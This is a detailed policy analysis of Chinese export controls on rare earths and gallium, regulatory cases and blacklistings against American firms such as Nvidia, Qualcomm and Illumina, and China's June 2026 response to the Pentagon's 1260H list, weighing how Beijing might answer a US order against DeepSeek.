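American supplies fell most steeply in the first weeks of licensing. Chinese magnet exports to the United States dropped to 46.4 tonnes in May 2025, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths* gives a total of about 22,600 tonnes between January 2023 and April 2026, or about 565 tonnes a month, so the May shipments were less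 than a tenth of the average. Ford shut the Chicago plant that builds its Explorer for a week that month because it had run short of magnets.

Shipments recovered over the summer but did not return to their old level. By the centre's count, they were 22% lower in the twelve months to April 2026 than in the previous twelve months. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) puts 2026 shipments, up to the July report, at 20% below the 2022 to 2024 average.

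Global Trade Alert examined six months after the Busan meeting and found that China had exported 33.2 million kilograms of magnets, a quarter more than usual for that part of the year. The United States, however, received fewer than in the same months of any of the previous four years. American tariffs may have put off some buyers, and others may have been using up stocks. But since China clearly had enough magnets to sell, slow licensing probably held back at least part of the American supply.

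The August 2026 figures alone are poor evidence that China was putting pressure on Washington. Supplies to the United States fell again that month, to 512 tonnes, 13% less than a year earlier, and the research firm Capital Economics said Beijing "appears willing to test the limits of the truce" by approving licences more slowly. But exports to Germany fell by 22% in the same month, and Germany was not negotiating with China at a summit.

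Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026) reports a far worse estimate, made in November 2026 by Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They found that American rare earth imports were still nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions. Magnet shipments had fallen by much less, so the two sets of figures probably count different goods. The United States imports most of its heavy rare earths inside finished products, and even before the controls it bought only traces of dysprosium and terbium as raw material. A 75% fall in raw material imports could therefore be small in tonnage but still seriously harm the few companies that need them. The Northern Miner's *China's rare earths lead seen lasting post-summit*, citing an analysis by the research firm BMI, confirms that exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium stayed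 well below earlier levels in 2026.

Japan is a clearer example of how China can single out one country. Beijing tightened controls on sales to Japanese companies in January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's comments on Taiwan. In July magnet exports to Japan were 52% lower than a year earlier. By August the fall had narrowed to 17%, but exports of rare earth compounds were down 48% and those of unwrought tungsten 95%, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026). China's total magnet exports had reached a record in the first half of the year, according to Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026).

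The controls raised the price of gallium outside China to a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, more than three times the price at the start of 2025, while the price inside China hardly moved. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* concludes that exports to the United States had not resumed in any meaningful way, although China had suspended its ban in November 2025. The 2023 licensing requirement still applied, and it was evidently enough to keep supplies low.

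With a price gap that wide, traders can also profit by getting the material out through a third country. They had already done this with antimony. Reuters reported in July 2025 that since the ban, the United States had imported unusually large amounts of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, which produce little of the metal. China's threat to punish such traders had not stopped them. Rerouting gets some material past a ban, but the buyer pays more and can't count on the next delivery.

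### From the controls to the truce

China obtained a first deal within about two months of imposing the controls. In June 2025 the United States agreed, among other things, to keep admitting Chinese students to its universities, and the Trump administration expected American carmakers to regain access to rare earths and magnets. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* warned that the arrangement would probably not last because relations were so unstable. The warning proved correct, as both governments had brought in new restrictions by October.

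China announced its October rules three weeks before Trump and Xi were to meet. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, judged at the time that the rules gave Beijing more leverage for the meeting. The Wire China (2025) concludes that the new rare earth restrictions forced Washington to postpone its blacklist rule in Busan. According to an interview in The Wire China, the blacklist rule would have affected thousands of Chinese companies.

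China gave up little in the truce. The controls it suspended were three weeks old, and the most far-reaching part had not yet taken effect. But the truce also covered tariffs and other measures on both sides, so it is better evidence that minerals gave China a strong position than that they forced the United States to give way on everything.

After Busan, Washington said China had promised to "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. The White House dropped that language after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and said only that China would address American concerns about shortages, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told S&P Global (2026) that the new wording suggested China would keep its licensing system. The September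 summit in Washington made no progress on the restrictions either, Fulco reports in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*.

### Which controls remain suspended

China first suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports on 9 November 2025, until 27 November 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Nov. 10)* (2025). When Beijing extended most of the truce on 9 November 2026, it did not change that end date, and for two weeks it was unclear whether the ban would return.

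On 24 November, three days before the deadline, the ministry extended the suspension from 28 November to 27 January 2027. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) confirms that the extension also covers superhard materials and the stricter checks on graphite. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the prohibition on exports to American military users stays in force.

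| Chinese control | American act before it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 | Chip controls, October 2022 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users, December 2024 | Chip controls, 2 December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, and stricter graphite checks, December 2024 | Chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
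| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Global tariffs, April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rules, including foreign-made goods, October 2025 | Blacklist rule for subsidiaries, September 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund called the extension a suspension of restrictions specific to the United States, "not an elimination of China's export-control regime", in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a Voice of America report published by Alaska Native News. Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher, told Global Times that the extension showed China's "continued goodwill and flexibility". Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. American buyers no longer face a general ban, but their suppliers still need licences. The price of gallium shows that lifting a ban can change little.

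### Whether the leverage will last

Some analysts think China can keep using minerals this way for years. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* estimates that most new projects outside China will not reach scale before about 2035, and CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* also expects new capacity to take years. Money is as much of an obstacle as engineering. For decades, China's subsidies and large plants kept its prices too low for foreign producers to survive. A company that opened a gallium refinery because the metal sold for $1,850 a kilogram could be ruined if Beijing let exports flow again and the price fell back to its early 2025 level.

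Teer therefore argues that building more mines and refineries will not be enough. Western governments would also have to protect demand for minerals produced outside China and deter Beijing by preparing to retaliate together.

The opposing view is that China's export controls lose force each time it uses them. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, argued that China's leverage "peaks now and is already degrading", because American and allied processing plants would begin operating during the one-year pause agreed in Busan. C3 Solutions' *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat* describes a wave of Trump administration measures and bipartisan bills in response to the threat. The United States has also signed more than 40 agreements on critical minerals during Trump's second term, though Baskaran says most are not legally binding.

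Events in the year since Busan support the first view for now. The pause has run its original term, and American companies are still short of some heavy rare earths. But a plant that has just started up can't replace China's output, and its effect wouldn't show in the trade figures yet. The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly those plants can grow, and whether governments will keep subsidising them once supplies from China improve. If the estimate of 2035 is roughly right, Beijing can use minerals as a serious threat for most of a decade. It also has a reason to restrict exports sparingly, because every new shortage makes it easier for Western governments to justify the subsidies.

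### Minerals as an answer to the DeepSeek order

Beijing is unlikely to use this leverage in response to an American purchasing ban from which DeepSeek loses few sales. China imposed all four earlier rounds of controls in response to measures that affected whole industries or most of its exports to the United States, and none followed a restriction on one company's products.

The extension of 24 November is even stronger evidence. Beijing renewed the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony five weeks after the ministry's threat over DeepSeek, and a week after also threatening countermeasures over remote access to chips. Beijing could have retaliated by doing nothing, because the ban would have returned automatically on 28 November. It could have presented that as the end of a temporary favour.

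Reviving the controls would also put Chinese companies at risk. The United States has suspended its rule extending the blacklist to subsidiaries only until 10 January (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). If China broke the truce over DeepSeek, Washington could reinstate the rule, which would affect thousands of Chinese companies.

The ministry could instead process licences for a few American buyers more slowly. This would take little effort and be easy to reverse, but, as is usual with hidden countermeasures, Washington might not notice, because monthly shipments already rise and fall so much.

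A tariff dispute is much more likely to bring the mineral controls back. On 25 November, the day after China extended the suspension, the US announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including 20% on Chinese goods. Unless the two governments extend the truce again, the October 2025 rules on foreign-made goods will take effect on 11 January 2027, the date Global Trade Alert now lists.

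## Investigations and blacklisting of American companies, 2024 and 2025

Mineral controls affect every foreign buyer of a material, but Beijing can also put pressure on a single company through its competition regulator, its anti-dumping investigators or the unreliable entity list. In 2024 and 2025 it used these tools against Nvidia, Google, Qualcomm, several makers of analog chips, the gene-sequencing company Illumina and TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes Chinese chips apart. Most of these steps came within two weeks of an American tariff or export restriction, but some also had separate legal grounds.

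| Target | Chinese step | American act shortly before | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Antitrust investigation, December 2024 | Chip export controls, 2 December 2024 | Preliminary finding against the company, no final one |
| Google | Antitrust investigation, February 2025 | 10% tariff on Chinese goods | Dropped in September 2025, according to the press |
| Illumina | Unreliable entity list, 4 February 2025; import ban, 4 March | 10% tariff, then a rise to 20% | Ban lifted in November 2025, but the company stayed on the list |
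| American analog chips | Anti-dumping investigation, 13 September 2025 | 23 more Chinese companies on the US export blacklist | No known result |
| TechInsights | Unreliable entity list, 9 October 2025 | Blacklist rule for subsidiaries, 29 September | No known suspension |
| Qualcomm | Antitrust investigation, 10 October 2025 | Blacklist rule for subsidiaries, 29 September | No known result |

### Nvidia and the Mellanox conditions

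China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), opened its investigation of Nvidia a week after the United States tightened its chip controls in December 2024. The case concerns Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox for about $7 billion, which SAMR had approved more than four years earlier. Mellanox was an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. Mergers between foreign companies need Chinese approval if the companies sell enough in China, and SAMR's approval was the last major one Nvidia needed.

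SAMR gave its approval in April 2020 with seven conditions, two of them secret, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The public conditions required Nvidia to continue supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and to keep its products compatible with competitors' hardware.

American export controls made the supply condition hard for Nvidia to meet, because it could offer Chinese customers only weakened chips such as the H20. Nvidia has told investors that SAMR's findings relate to its compliance with those controls. If so, Nvidia could not have met the condition in full without breaking American law.

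SAMR announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia on 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Spain. The finding was one sentence long and named no punishment (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). The regulator had reached its conclusion weeks earlier and held it back to give Chinese negotiators more leverage, according to the Financial Times article *China rules that Nvidia violated its antitrust laws* (Wu and Leng, 2025).

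The law allows a fine of 1% to 10% of the previous year's revenue. Nvidia's annual sales in China were about $17 billion, according to Calcalist, so a fine based on those sales alone would be between $170 million and $1.7 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business now earns $1.7 billion in about two days. A fine based on worldwide revenue would be several times higher. An order to treat Chinese customers equally would be a worse problem, because Nvidia could not obey it while the American controls last.

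As of 3 December 2026, SAMR had not announced a final finding. Nvidia became eligible in April to ask for the merger conditions to end, but they bind the company until the regulator removes them.

The conditions have also become a political problem for Nvidia in Washington. On 2 December John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, said Nvidia had agreed to keep critical technology out of the United States to win approval for the Mellanox deal. He attributed the claim to a closed-door interview with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, but did not say which technology the agreement covered or whether it still applies (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*). Nvidia declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the two secret conditions. If Moolenaar is right, Beijing used a merger review to influence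 where an American company keeps its technology, years before it opened an investigation.

### Google

SAMR opened its investigation of Google in February 2025, the month Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods, and released few details. The case centred on Android and its effect on Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi, according to OODA Loop's *China drops Google antitrust probe during US trade talks*. The complaint was plausible, since phone makers in many countries depend on Android and competition authorities elsewhere have fined Google over Android. But SAMR never published a finding, so outsiders can't judge how strong its case was. Google faced the same range of fines as Nvidia.

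The Financial Times reported on 18 September 2025 that SAMR was ending its investigation of Google, citing two people briefed on the decision. Beijing had not announced it, according to Trivium China's *China reportedly drops antitrust probe into Google* (2025). Trump and Xi were due to speak by phone the next day. Bloomberg's *China Drops Google Probe During US Trade Talks, FT Says* (2025) suggested that Beijing might have meant the decision as a peace offering. According to The Standard's *Beijing drops Google probe shifting focus to Nvidia in US trade talks*, it also let the regulator concentrate on Nvidia, which gave Beijing more leverage.

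SAMR announced a finding against one American company and reportedly dropped its case against another within four days, both during trade negotiations. A change in the evidence could explain either decision, but it is less likely to explain both.

### Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks

The Qualcomm investigation has the best legal grounds of the three antitrust cases. Qualcomm, an American designer of phone and car chips, agreed in May 2023 to buy Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let vehicles communicate with each other and with roadside equipment. Verdict, citing media reports, put the price at $350 million to $400 million.

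Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks was too small to normally require notifying SAMR, China's market regulator, but Chinese law lets SAMR demand notification of smaller deals that may harm competition. SAMR says it demanded notification in March 2024 and Qualcomm replied that it would abandon the purchase. Qualcomm then completed it in June 2025 without notifying SAMR. MLex's *China says Qualcomm admits to facts in unreported Autotalks deal* (2025) summarises SAMR's account, including its statement that Qualcomm acknowledged the relevant facts.

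Competition authorities in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States shared China's concerns and closely scrutinized Qualcomm's first attempt to buy Autotalks (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Qualcomm completes Autotalks acquisition a year after global antitrust scrutiny*). European and British officials had no reason to help Beijing in a trade dispute.

The timing is harder to explain on legal grounds. SAMR opened the case on 10 October 2025, eleven days after the United States extended its export blacklists to subsidiaries and a day after China announced its widest mineral controls. Bloomberg's *China Opens Antitrust Probe of Qualcomm’s Autotalks Deal* (2025) noted that a meeting between Trump and Xi was approaching. SAMR said it had acted on a tip-off, but Qualcomm had announced the purchase four months earlier, and the regulator had already objected to it once.

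Under China's Anti-Monopoly Law, SAMR can fine a buyer up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) for completing a deal without approval if the deal did not harm competition. If the deal did harm competition, SAMR can fine the buyer up to 10% of its annual sales and order it to undo the deal. Autotalks is small, so the larger fine would be far out of proportion to what Qualcomm bought.

Delay can hurt a company more than a fine. In 2018 Qualcomm gave up its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because it could not get Chinese approval, according to Caixin Global's *Qualcomm Faces China Antitrust Probe Over Unapproved Autotalks Deal* (2025). SAMR did not have to prove that Qualcomm had done anything wrong. A company therefore has good reason to worry about its next purchase even if the Autotalks case ends in a small fine.

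### The dumping case on analog chips

On 13 September 2025 the Commerce Ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and temperature or control the flow of power. Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than they cost at home, and a government that finds dumping can add a duty to the import price. The investigation covers two kinds of analog chip, both made with older production methods. TrendForce's *China Opens Analog Chip Dumping Probe Against TI, Broadcom and Others* (2025) lists the companies concerned as Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and Onsemi.

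MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025) reports that the ministry's investigation followed a petition that an industry association in Jiangsu province filed on 23 July. According to the petition, imports of the American chips rose by 37% between 2022 and 2024 while their prices fell by 52%. Together, these figures imply that Chinese buyers were getting over a third more chips for about a third less money, which would hurt any local competitor. But 2022 came at the end of a worldwide chip shortage, when prices were unusually high, so part of the fall would probably have happened anyway. To prove dumping, the ministry would also have to compare the chips' prices in China with their prices in the United States.

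The petition alleged that the American companies were selling below their home prices, with a dumping margin of more than 300%. A duty of that size would more than quadruple the import price. The market at stake is small compared with China's whole analog market. *China Probe on US Analog Chips Could Unlock USD350 Million Market* (Wei, 2025) puts the opportunity for Chinese manufacturers at about 2.5 billion yuan. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese industry media valued the whole market at around 195 billion yuan in 2024.

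The ministry opened the investigation just after the United States had added 23 more China-based companies to its export blacklist, and a day before the trade talks in Spain. Chinese rules give the ministry 60 days to decide whether to act on a dumping petition, and it acted on day 52. Although the timing looks like retaliation, the ministry would have had to decide by about 21 September even if the United States had done nothing.

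The ministry's own comments made it less plausible that this was an ordinary dumping case. Asked about the case, its spokesperson complained that the United States had abused export controls and "maliciously blocked and suppressed" Chinese chips and AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches anti-dumping probe into certain U.S. analog IC chips* (2025). Those complaints have no bearing on whether Texas Instruments sells its chips too cheaply. On the same day, the ministry opened a second investigation, into whether American measures discriminate against China's chip industry.

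The case also gave Beijing a way to collect information. In questionnaires published in October, the ministry asked the American companies for their sales in China and their costs and profits in both countries, as Bloomberg's *China Seeks Sensitive Data From US Firms in Semiconductor Probe* (2025) describes. A company that refuses to answer risks a higher duty, because the investigators can then rely on the petitioners' figures. Anti-dumping investigators in other countries ask similar questions, but few belong to a ministry that also runs export controls and retaliation.

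The ministry expected to finish the anti-dumping investigation by 13 September 2026 but could extend it by six months. *Ministry of Commerce closes consultation on anti-dumping investigation*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules, lists no step after 28 November 2025. No record of a duty or a formal end to the case has been found.

### The unreliable entity list

The unreliable entity list gives the Commerce Ministry much more freedom than antitrust and dumping cases, which require at least an alleged breach of commercial law. The ministry announced the list on 31 May 2019, about two weeks after the United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its export blacklist and American suppliers began to cut it off. The ministry was clearly threatening those suppliers, but it named none of them.

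China published the rules on 19 September 2020. A foreign company can be put on the list for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or for causing serious damage by breaking off normal dealings with a Chinese company or discriminating against one. The second ground puts American companies in a difficult position, because American law can require them to stop selling to Chinese companies such as Huawei.

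A listing does not carry a fixed punishment. Yicai Global's *Illumina is on China's Unreliable Entity List* sets out the measures from which the authorities can choose. They can:

- restrict or ban the company's trade with China
- restrict or ban its investment in China
- keep its staff and vehicles out of the country
- limit or cancel its staff's work and residence permits
- fine it
- take "other necessary measures".

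The rules also let the ministry give a company time to correct its behaviour, and let Chinese firms apply for permission to trade with a listed company.

Beijing first used the list in February 2023, almost four years after the first threat, when it added Lockheed Martin and a unit of Raytheon over arms sales to Taiwan. Neither listing had anything to do with Huawei. American defence companies sell little in China, so the list became a serious commercial threat only when the ministry began to use it against companies with customers there.

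### Illumina: from listing to import ban

Illumina, based in San Diego, is a leading maker of machines that read DNA. The ministry listed it on 4 February 2025 in response to the new 10% American tariff. In the same announcement, the ministry listed PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein. It had been investigating PVH since September 2024 over an alleged boycott of cotton from Xinjiang, but had announced no such investigation of Illumina.

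Liao reports in *China Adds US Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina to Unreliable Entity List* that the ministry accused Illumina of cutting ties with Chinese companies and discriminating against them. The ministry did not publicly say which dealings it meant. Yicai Global points to Illumina's lobbying of Congress on the BIOSECURE Act, a bill to keep American federal money from certain Chinese biotechnology companies, including MGI, Illumina's main Chinese competitor. Beijing therefore had a specific grievance against Illumina as well as a tariff to respond to, and MGI stood to gain from the listing.

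On 4 March, a month after the listing and as Washington doubled the tariff to 20%, the ministry banned Illumina from exporting gene sequencers to China, with immediate effect. It also added other American companies, mostly in defence, to its lists that day, according to Ropes & Gray's *The Illumina Ban and What It Means for Life Science Companies* (2025).

The immediate damage to Illumina was limited. China brought in about 7% of its revenue, roughly $300 million a year, according to MedTech Dive. Illumina's shares fell about 4% overnight but recovered most of the loss, Medical Device Network reports. The ban covered the company's machines but not the chemicals used in each run, which are its main source of income. Chinese hospitals and universities could therefore keep using the machines they already had.

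The longer-term effect is worse for Illumina, because a laboratory that buys an MGI machine will buy MGI's chemicals for years. Six days after the ban, Illumina lowered its profit forecast and announced about $100 million in cost cuts for 2025.

The ban lasted just over eight months. On 5 November 2025, after the Busan meeting, the ministry said it would lift the ban from 10 November. But Illumina stayed on the list, and customers in China still needed government approval to buy its instruments, as Illumina (2025) told investors. This gives hospitals an easy reason to choose a Chinese machine that needs no permit over an American one that does.

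### TechInsights and research on Huawei's chips

TechInsights, based in Ottawa, buys electronic products, takes them apart and sells reports on what it finds. In 2023 it examined Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found a more advanced Chinese-made processor than many American officials had thought possible under US export controls. In early October 2025 it reported that Huawei's Ascend AI chips contained parts from Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. This embarrassed Huawei, whose chips Beijing promotes as a domestic alternative to Nvidia's.

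Less than a week later, on 9 October, the Commerce Ministry put TechInsights on the unreliable entity list. It barred organisations and individuals in China from dealing with the company, particularly from sending it data or sensitive information. Most of the other companies it listed that day were in defence. The ministry accused the group of offences such as military cooperation with Taiwan and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies.

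Losing Chinese sources may matter more to TechInsights than losing Chinese customers. It can buy a Huawei phone outside China, but an AI chip built for Chinese data centres is much harder to get without help from someone in the country. American officials use research on Chinese chips to judge whether their export controls work, so the listing could leave them less well informed.

The date of the listing is consistent with both a general reply to Washington and a response to the reports on Huawei. The ministry announced the listing together with its widest mineral controls, ten days after the American blacklist rule, which suggests that it had prepared the measures as a package. But the reports on Huawei explain why the ministry chose a Canadian research firm, which a general reply to Washington would not.

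### What the truce suspended

In November 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said Xi had agreed in Busan that China "will terminate" its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including the antitrust and anti-dumping cases. SupplyChainBrain reported that, according to an unnamed American official, this covered Nvidia and Qualcomm.

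A year later, there is little public sign that China has done so. SAMR has not publicly closed the Nvidia case or announced a final finding. In the legal proceedings note of its report for the quarter to 28 June, Qualcomm (2026) describes lawsuits with the chip designer Arm and the technology company ParkerVision, but no Chinese antitrust case. That case may have ended quietly, as Google's apparently did, or Qualcomm may not have thought it important enough to describe. Beijing may also have stopped work on all these cases. Even if the Nvidia case is dormant, SAMR could revive it in a day, without a new complaint or any mention of DeepSeek.

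The 11 American companies for which China extended a suspension of restrictions in November 2026 are almost certainly the 11 that the ministry put on the unreliable entity list on 4 April 2025, after Trump's global tariffs. Many of them, including Skydio and BRINC, make drones. Ma reports that during the suspension, Chinese companies that want to deal with them may apply for approval, which the ministry says it will grant if an application meets the requirements. Officials therefore still see each deal before it happens and could slow the approvals without ending the suspension. TechInsights is Canadian, so an extension for American companies does not help it.

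During the truce, on 27 March 2026, China's Commerce Ministry also opened two investigations into American policies rather than individual companies, including bans on high-tech exports to China and limits on trade in green products. In September the ministry extended both to 27 December, citing their complexity, according to Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026). The new deadline is two weeks before the truce ends.

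### How much the timing proves

An investigation's closeness in time to a US measure is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Washington imposed or announced new tariffs on China in February, March and April 2025 and tightened its chip rules repeatedly. A Chinese regulator that chose its dates at random would often have acted within two weeks of one of these measures. Journalists also tend to remember the investigations that came soon after a US measure and pay little attention to the others.

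None of the six cases in the table began between May and August 2025, when the two governments had lowered their tariffs and were mostly talking. Three began in the five weeks from 13 September, when relations were getting worse. With so few cases, this could be chance, but it would fit Beijing choosing the dates for political reasons.

The way the cases ended, or were supposed to end, is better evidence of their purpose. SAMR reportedly dropped the Google investigation just before a call between the two presidents, and the White House listed the end of the chip investigations among China's concessions, along with soybean purchases. A competition authority that cared only about competition would have no reason to let a trade deal settle its cases. China imposed the Illumina ban at the time of a tariff increase and lifted it as part of the truce, although Illumina was still accused of the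 same conduct.

The allegations were not necessarily invented. Qualcomm acknowledged the facts in its case, and a trade association had filed the petition on analog chips weeks before the American blacklisting. The two explanations are compatible if Beijing keeps plausible cases in reserve and decides when to use them. Qualcomm closed its purchase in June, but SAMR waited until October. Nvidia had been selling weaker chips to China for about two years before SAMR objected. In both cases the company's conduct gave SAMR a reason to act but does not explain the timing.

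Beijing would find it harder to build such a case against DeepSeek's most direct American competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, so SAMR has no Chinese sales on which to base a fine. Nvidia and Qualcomm are easier targets, but neither was involved in the DeepSeek order.

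## June 2026: the reply to the Pentagon's list of Chinese companies

The closest precedent for a Chinese reply to the DeepSeek order came on 22 June 2026, when China retaliated against a US measure that restricts government purchasing, even though the trade truce was in force. The dispute had begun two weeks earlier, when the US Defense Department updated its 1260H list of "Chinese military companies".

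### The update of 8 June

The Pentagon added 65 entities to the list and removed ten. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), 17 of these were companies listed in their own right, and the other 48 were subsidiaries of companies already on the list. The 17 included the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu, the carmakers BYD and NIO, the robot maker Unitree, and WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes drugs for other companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the list now has 188 names, up from about 130 the year before.

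The Pentagon had already listed Tencent in January 2025 and kept it on the list, though some accounts, including Arnold & Porter's, count it as an addition. Beijing protested the 2025 listing of Tencent and the battery maker CATL but did not visibly retaliate, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*.

The Pentagon published only a sentence or two of reasons for listing each company. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes Alibaba and Baidu as "indirectly affiliated" with the agency that oversees China's state-owned companies. It also calls them contributors to military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, because of their affiliation with the industry ministry. The notice does not explain either affiliation. The ministry regulates the whole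 Chinese technology sector, so almost any large Chinese technology company has some dealings with it.

### What a listing does to a company

When Congress created the list in a law for the 2021 fiscal year, a listing had no direct legal consequences. It was mainly a warning to American companies that they might not want to do business with the firms named. Congress has since added restrictions, most of them on defence contracts. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones.

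| In force from | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2026 | Contractors may not use a listed company's AI products in performing a Pentagon contract without a waiver |
| 29 June 2026 | New contract rules carry out a ban on Pentagon contracts with companies that employ lobbyists for listed firms |
| 30 June 2026 | The Pentagon may not buy directly from listed companies or from firms they control |
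| 18 December 2026 | The Pentagon may not buy 3D printers made by listed companies, with exceptions for intelligence work |
| About June 2027 (estimate) | No executive agency may buy biotechnology from certain companies, including listed ones |
| 30 June 2027 | The Pentagon may not buy goods or services that include a listed company's products |

The ban on direct purchases may have made little immediate difference because of the kind of companies on the list, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). The Pentagon was unlikely to buy cars from BYD, for example. The 2027 ban could matter more, because defence contractors will have to check whether their own products contain those of listed companies. Lawyers disagree about how far down the supply chain they will have to check. WilmerHale reads the law as allowing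 finished goods that merely contain a listed company's components, while Kobes and colleagues think the question is open until the Pentagon writes the detailed rules.

A listed company can also lose business that is still legal. Geopolitechs argues that many multinationals will avoid listed companies altogether rather than work out what the law allows. Investors are also worried because Congress has told the president to report within two years on whether companies on the 1260H list also belong on a Treasury list that would bar Americans from trading their shares. Shares of Alibaba, Baidu and NIO all trade in the United States.

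### The two Chinese notices of 22 June

The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 13 June and acted nine days later. Geopolitechs had put the chance of retaliation at about 30%, partly because Beijing had not responded to the 2025 listings and had rarely responded to other American restrictions since the Busan meeting.

Two Chinese ministries published their notices within minutes of each other, according to Trivium China's *Beijing targets US defense and rare earth firms with new restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Ministry cut off exports of dual-use goods to 10 American entities, and the Finance Ministry barred Chinese public bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies.

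| | Commerce Ministry, Announcement No. 23 | Finance Ministry, Notice No. 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 US entities | 46 US companies |
| Prohibition | No exports of dual-use goods to them, and no transfers of Chinese-origin dual-use goods from other countries | No government purchases of products they manufacture |
| Who must comply | Exporters in China, and any person or organisation abroad | Bodies that buy under China's government procurement system |
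| Exemption | Exporters may apply to the ministry in special circumstances | US-invested companies established in China |
| Legal basis given | Export Control Law and dual-use regulations | "Relevant laws and regulations" |
| Start | Immediately | Immediately |
| End date | None | None |

Reports of 56 targets add the two lists together. No name is on both, but the number of independent companies is well below 56 because some groups have more than one business listed. Units of Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and General Dynamics, together with a joint venture that makes the Javelin missile, account for 13 of the 46 names on the purchasing list. The defence group BAE Systems has a business on each list, with the former Ball Aerospace on the export list and BAE Systems, Inc. on the purchasing list.

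The 10 entities on the export list fall into three groups:

- **Drones, robots and their parts:** Red Cat, Teal Drones, IMSAR, Jaia Robotics and the motor maker Aveox.
- **Defence and aerospace contractors:** Ball Aerospace, Oshkosh Defense and L3Harris Maritime Services.
- **Rare earths:** MP Materials, which runs the only major American rare earth mine, and USA Rare Earth, which is building up its production.

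The purchasing list consists mostly of arms makers, including large, long-established companies and newer firms such as Anduril, Shield AI and Saronic. It also includes a few companies with large civilian businesses, such as Oceaneering, which does undersea work, and Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras.

The Finance Ministry gave no reason for its ban, according to *China hits back at US sanctions on tech giants*, an Associated Press report carried by Action News Jax. Three days later, the Commerce Ministry said both measures were a reply to the Pentagon's list and described all the companies as "military-related", in remarks published by MOFCOM. That description fits the two rare earth firms less obviously than Lockheed Martin. But the Pentagon had invested $400 million in MP Materials the year before, and the US Commerce Department had committed $1.6 billion to USA Rare Earth, according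 to a Bloomberg story in Treasury & Risk (2026). By listing the two firms, Beijing treated the US effort to replace Chinese minerals as part of US defence.

### How the export control list works

Unlike ordinary export licences, which depend on the product, the export control list applies to specific customers. Exporters may not send a listed company any dual-use goods, even those the Commerce Ministry would normally license. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises exporters, traces the list to Article 18 of the Export Control Law and Articles 28 to 30 of the dual-use regulations in its note *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026).

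The ministry gave suppliers no time to wind down their dealings with the 10 American entities, so exporters had to stop work even on half-finished orders. The ban also applies outside China, because Article 49 of the regulations lets the ministry control what people in other countries do with Chinese dual-use goods. For example, a distributor in Singapore that holds Chinese magnets may not sell them to Red Cat. The ban covers only dual-use goods.

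The law lets the ministry take a company off its list, but the notice of 22 June does not mention removal. A company on the Pentagon's list can ask for reconsideration under a published procedure.

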